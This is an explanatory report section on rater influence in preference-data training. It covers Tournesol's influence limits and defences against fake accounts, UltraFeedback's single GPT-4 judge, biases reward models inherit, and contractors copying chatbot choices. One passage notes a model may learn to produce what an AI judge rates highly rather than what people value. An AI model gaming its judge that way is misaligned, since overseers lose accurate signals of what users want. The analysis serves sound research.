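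A small ε means strong protection. If ε = 0.1 and a model has a 10 percent chance of preferring blunt criticism, no single person can raise that chance above about 11 percent. Twenty people acting together could raise it to 74 percent, because their effects multiply.

To achieve this, at each training step a developer adds up the changes that each person's data would make to the model, shrinks any person's total that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the sum over all people. Because the limit applies to everything a person has contributed, it restricts people who rate thousands of different items, which Tournesol's separate limit for each score does not. Without the noise, one person's small effects could still build up over many steps, and the guarantee would fail.

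The noise makes results less accurate for small pools. Publishing one percentage from 200 people with ε = 0.1 would typically add noise of about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.07 points for 20,000 people. Training a model involves thousands of steps, and each uses up some of the privacy protection, so forty contractors are far too few. Allouah and colleagues show that adding noise in proportion to L makes any voting rule with a limit of L differentially private, but Solidago doesn't add this noise to the scores on the website.

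### Duplicate accounts

All these limits apply to accounts, and one person can open many. The 200 raters favored gentle criticism over blunt criticism by 132 to 68, but somebody who added 65 fake accounts could give blunt criticism the majority without exceeding any limit.

Tournesol's first defence against fake accounts is to check each contributor's email address. It trusts addresses from organizations such as the World Health Organization, where an outsider can't easily get many, but not Gmail addresses. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues admitted that this excluded most potential contributors and still couldn't rule out fake accounts.

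Other people can gain trust when users vouch for them. A user with trust t who vouches for n accounts passes 0.8 · t / (n + 5) to each, and no account's trust can exceed 1. Someone with full trust who vouches for a single friend gives that friend 0.13. If they vouch for 95 fake accounts instead, each gets 0.008, or 0.76 in total, and the total can never reach 0.8. The fake accounts can vouch for further fakes, but each round passes on at most 80 percent of the trust from the round before. The sum 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … equals 4, so a fully trusted attacker can create at most as much trust as four fully trusted people have, however many fake accounts they make.

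Tournesol's users asked that untrusted accounts have some influence, so Solidago raises low voting weights on each video to a common minimum. It limits the total weight added to 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who compared the video. If 30 fully trusted people have compared it, the limit is 5. Four newcomers with no trust would then each get a full vote, while a thousand fake accounts would each get 0.005 of a vote and could together move the score by at most 0.5.

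If only untrusted accounts have compared a video, the allowance is 2. Their combined effect is then at most 0.2, which the website displays as 19.6, just under the threshold for a recommendation. An attacker therefore can't get an obscure video recommended with untrusted accounts alone, no matter how many they use. But honest newcomers share the same allowance, so many fake accounts can reduce the newcomers' influence to almost nothing.

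How a system verifies contributors affects who is in the pool. Trusting certain email addresses favours people who work or study at recognized institutions, and vouching favours people who know someone there. A company that pays its raters needs these methods less because it can check identities when it hires. Verification is a more serious problem for an open site such as Arena, where anyone can vote.

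### What language-model training would need

Tournesol's developers named language models as a long-term goal in 2021, and the Solidago paper still listed them as future work in 2024. In November 2026, Bonnet-Weill and colleagues' example of Lipschitz resilience in practical use was still Tournesol's video recommendations. None of these papers reports a language model trained with a limit on each contributor's influence.

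A developer who wanted to try Tournesol's method would first need data that records who made each judgement and has several people judge the same answers. PRISM records who made each judgement, but each conversation has only one rater, so with L = 0.1 no answer's score could be more than 0.1 from the default.

A reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated. The type of Bradley-Terry model that Tournesol uses gives such items a score of zero. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to new items by describing each one with features, and shows that this can lower an item's score when a rater prefers it. Suppose answer A is fairly formal, B is very formal and C is not formal at all. If a rater prefers A to B, the model learns that formality is bad. This lowers A's own score,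 and A may drop below C as a result. The paper proves that this can't happen with certain kinds of features, such as labels that sort items into separate categories. There is no such guarantee for the features inside a large reward model.

One could instead train a personal reward model for each rater, predict everyone's score for a new answer, and take the regularized median of the predictions. But heavy raters help shape the features that the personal models share, so they could change the scores predicted for other people, and the limit of L would no longer hold. The shared part of the reward model would need its own influence bound, perhaps from user-level differential privacy. To avoid a similar security risk, Tournesol lets people influence only the scores of videos they have compared themselves.

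Finally, the limit L has to account for how RLHF amplifies score differences. One rater could widen the gap between two answers by 2L, by raising one score by L and lowering the other by L. This would multiply the odds of the first answer by e^(2L/β). With L = 0.1 and β = 0.1, a choice that would be 50–50 without this rater would favor the first answer 88% to 12%. Keeping the shift to 5 percentage points would require an L of about 0.01, and it would then take at least 100 raters to raise an answer's score by 1.

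## When an AI judge supplies most of the ratings

Tournesol limits the influence of any one rater among many, but when an AI judge supplies the ratings, there may be only one rater. In UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset from 2023, every rating came from OpenAI's GPT-4.

### UltraFeedback's single rater

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* to give open-source developers more preference data than they could afford to buy from human raters. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they collected answers from four models chosen at random from a pool of 17, for a total of 255,864 answers.

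GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers to a prompt together, with a written description of what each score meant, and had to give a reason for each score. On instruction-following, for example, 1 meant an irrelevant answer and 5 meant one that met every requirement. Averaging each answer's four scores and pairing answers to the same prompt gives 340,025 comparisons, about twice as many as in Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

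GPT-4 is UltraFeedback's only rater, so the effective number of raters is one by the formula used for people, and weighting raters equally changes nothing. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models being rated, and it scored its own answers on about a quarter of the prompts. OpenAI's GPT models scored highest on all four qualities. They may well have been the best, but GPT-4's scores can't rule out a bias towards answers like its own.

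Cui and colleagues used the data to train UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, and UltraCM, a model that writes critiques. They then tuned a chat model, UltraLM, with reinforcement learning, using UltraRM's scores as the reward. UltraRM's training data also included three sets of human preferences, but GPT-4 supplied 45 percent of the 749,702 comparisons. The effective number of raters is therefore below 5, no matter how many people supplied the rest.

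GPT-4 also judged the result. On a sample of 266 comparisons from three sets of prompts, it preferred the tuned model to its rivals 67 percent of the time on average, and a majority of three students did so 64 percent of the time. The gap was wider on two of the sets. On one, the students chose the tuned model 68 percent of the time and GPT-4 chose it 57 percent of the time. On the other, the students chose it 46 percent of the time and GPT-4 chose it 61 percent of the time.

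### How common AI ratings have become

GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers kept using the dataset. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) used 19,579 examples from it, and *AIR* (2025) reused all its prompts. In October 2026, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* described preference data in general as "often based on LLM judges".

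No one seems to have published an estimate of how many of the ratings behind commercial models come from AI, but people still supply some. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wanted, and rate and critique several answers. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review.

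### What a judge inherits from pretraining

An AI judge has preferences before it learns from any ratings. So does a reward model, because developers build it from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing instead, and had each reward model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer.

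They then compared the ranks of two kinds of words that psychologists distinguish. "Agency" words, such as success and freedom, concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as love and friendship, concern relationships. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-ranked answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. In an earlier test of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the highest-scoring answer was "Love" for one and "Freedom" for the other.

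Raters can't have caused this difference, because the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words. To test how much of the difference ratings could remove, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. When they varied the number of comparisons, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after that many.

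One-word answers are a narrow test, and the training experiments covered only two values. Still, the results suggest that a small rater pool's influence is limited by the base model as well as by other raters. The representative panel that Sana and colleagues drew from PRISM supplied 5,737 comparisons, less than half the smallest amount in these experiments. They used DPO rather than a separate reward model, so the figures don't apply directly, but some of their tuned model's values probably came from Llama rather than the panel.

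### The judge's own raters and instructions

OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, so its preferences also came partly from human raters. Those raters' tastes indirectly influence every model trained on UltraFeedback, and the dataset doesn't record who they were. A similar influence might explain why the AI judges that Jha tested leaned toward crowdworkers.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that a judge's agreement with people means little if the people had no settled view and answered more or less arbitrarily. A model trained on the judge's ratings may then learn to produce what the judge rates highly instead of what anyone actually values.

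The written instructions matter too, including how to combine the scores. Take two answers with these invented scores:

| | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Average if truthfulness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.0 |
| Answer B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

A ranks higher under UltraFeedback's equal weights, but a developer who cares more about truth would choose B. UltraFeedback keeps the four scores separate, so anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them without collecting new ratings.

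### Whose opinions reward models match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models from 2023, including UltraRM, with the answers that 60 groups of Americans gave to 493 survey questions. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, treating each percentage as the share of a population that would choose that answer. Some models matched people much better than others overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education.

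These people's values may not have shaped the reward models. Under this method, a reward model that gives all the options about the same score looks like an evenly divided public, so it will seem closest to the most evenly divided groups.

When UltraRM scored sentences about people of various professions, religions and races, it consistently gave the stereotyped version a higher score, while most of the other models showed no clear pattern. The cause could be GPT-4's ratings, the human ratings or the Llama model it was built on.

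Elle also tried telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group. This had very little effect, and most models matched the group better without the instruction. With reward models like these, a developer can't make up for a missing rater pool by asking one model to answer as members of different groups.

Choosing a judge is therefore like choosing a rater. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a bias related to answer length in all of them except Skywork. A single figure for agreement with humans can hide such differences.

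### What AI judges do well

AI ratings are attractive mainly because they cost less, but UltraFeedback's ratings were also useful. Cui and colleagues trained one version of UltraRM on GPT-4's ratings alone and tested how often it predicted people's choices in four datasets. The table compares it with the version also trained on human preferences.

| Human choices to predict | GPT-4's ratings only | Human preferences added | Did the added data come from this dataset? |
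|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 66.7% | 71.0% | Yes |
| OpenAI, summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% | Yes |
| Stanford, community votes | 68.4% | 73.7% | Yes |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% | No |

Adding about 400,000 human comparisons helped on the three datasets they came from and made almost no difference on the fourth. Much of what the human data added seems specific to those raters and tasks. GPT-4 agreed with each of the three students about 60 percent of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another (56 percent). If raters mostly want the same thing but make careless mistakes, a good AI judge may be a better guide to their wishes than another person.

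An AI judge can also apply one written standard to a million answers, whereas Arena's voters became harder to please within months. Anyone can read the standard, object to it and rerun the same model with a different standard. That is rarely possible with human raters, because nobody wrote down their reasons. But the AI judges Jha tested were not always consistent, and often reversed their verdicts when the order of two answers was switched.

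AI and human ratings can also work better in combination. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash labeled the same 155,577 pairs of answers that Arena voters had judged, and researchers trained reward models on mixtures of the two sets of ratings. When an algorithm chose the weight of each comparison, the mixtures did better than either source alone and better than a mixture with equal weights. The algorithm raises a comparison's weight if it helps the reward model predict a small trusted set of ratings, such as Arena votes on specialized questions. Whoever supplies the trusted set then decides which of the other ratings count, including those from people.

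### Mistakes that judge and model share

An AI judge's biases affect every rating it gives, while a careless person's mistakes tend to average out. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, such as being swayed by an answer's length or position, and found that even strong ones remained highly susceptible to several.

Developers can correct some of these biases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a judge's confidence on identifiable groups of answers, such as those from models in the judge's own family. The adjustment also made the judge's predictions of human preferences more accurate. Biases that nobody has thought of are harder to correct. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, searched for them in three judges' choices on more than 27,000 pairs of answers.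 They used sparse autoencoders, much as Movva and colleagues did for human raters.

A judge may also miss errors for the same reason that a model makes them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 500 answers to difficult technical prompts and made four versions of each, each with a different kind of error. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command, so it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash then revised each faulty answer twice, once with feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without.

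The model fixed 95.6 percent of the errors with feedback and 86.3 percent without it. Yet a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the revision made without feedback 38 percent of the time and the one made with feedback 27 percent of the time, and called the rest ties. Often both revisions had fixed the error, so either could deserve to win. But in the 205 cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge picked that revision just 55 percent of the time.

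The judge was right much more often, 81 percent of the time, on errors that a small model, Qwen3-8B, could not fix alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right 88 percent of the time on errors that Gemini could fix by itself and 72 percent on errors for which Gemini had needed feedback. A stronger judge can therefore catch a weaker model's mistakes, but a developer training one of the best models has no judge much stronger than that model.

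An AI model wrote the feedback in this experiment, so the results show the value of knowing what is wrong, whoever points it out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations, which raised the share of problems that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 70 to 89 percent. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, the judge picked it 34 percent of the time. This could explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi, who used a reward model to compare revisions, found little benefit in such feedback in 2025.

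The evidence from real users is weaker. The researchers used an AI to check whether each revision had solved the problem, and its verdicts agreed with a human's only somewhat more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also removed about half of the feedback because it expressed a personal taste, such as asking for a vegan version of a recipe. Their results therefore concern mistakes that judges overlook. Judges might overlook minority tastes in the same way, but the experiments didn't test that.

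### Human raters who pass on a model's choices

Contractors hired to provide human ratings may use AI to produce them. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. Two said that people had been fired for using AI, and one of the three admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said it forbids the practice and removes anyone it catches.

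OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught, but Cox doesn't say how many or estimate how many ratings came from AI. The evidence shows that the practice exists, but it doesn't show that it is common enough to change a model.

It would be hard to measure how often raters let a chatbot choose for them. Contractors who check other people's work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable. These signs mostly appear in written comments, so someone who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a minute and clicks on its choice leaves hardly any of them.

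Such ratings would also make the usual measures understate concentration. Suppose 1,000 people each make 100 comparisons. According to the records, the effective number of raters is 1,000. If 100 of them copy their choices from the same model, that model is in effect one rater with 10 percent of the data, and the true number is about 92. If 300 of them copy it, the true number is about 11. Copying from different chatbots would raise the number only to the extent that the chatbots disagree.

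Most remedies for heavy raters would not detect that many people are submitting the same AI model's choices. Equal weight per person gives each of these people a full vote. A panel can meet all its demographic quotas even if a third of its members pass on the model's choices. Tournesol's limit would treat 300 such people as 300 separate contributors.

Quality checks could make the problem worse by favouring raters who copy an AI model. People who copy the same model agree with one another, which looks like careful work. Cai and Li's filter, which favours users who often pick the stronger model's answer, would rate someone who copies a good AI judge as fully attentive. A developer could instead show raters some pairs twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time, and check whether anyone's choices reverse on the same pairs as a well-known chatbot's.
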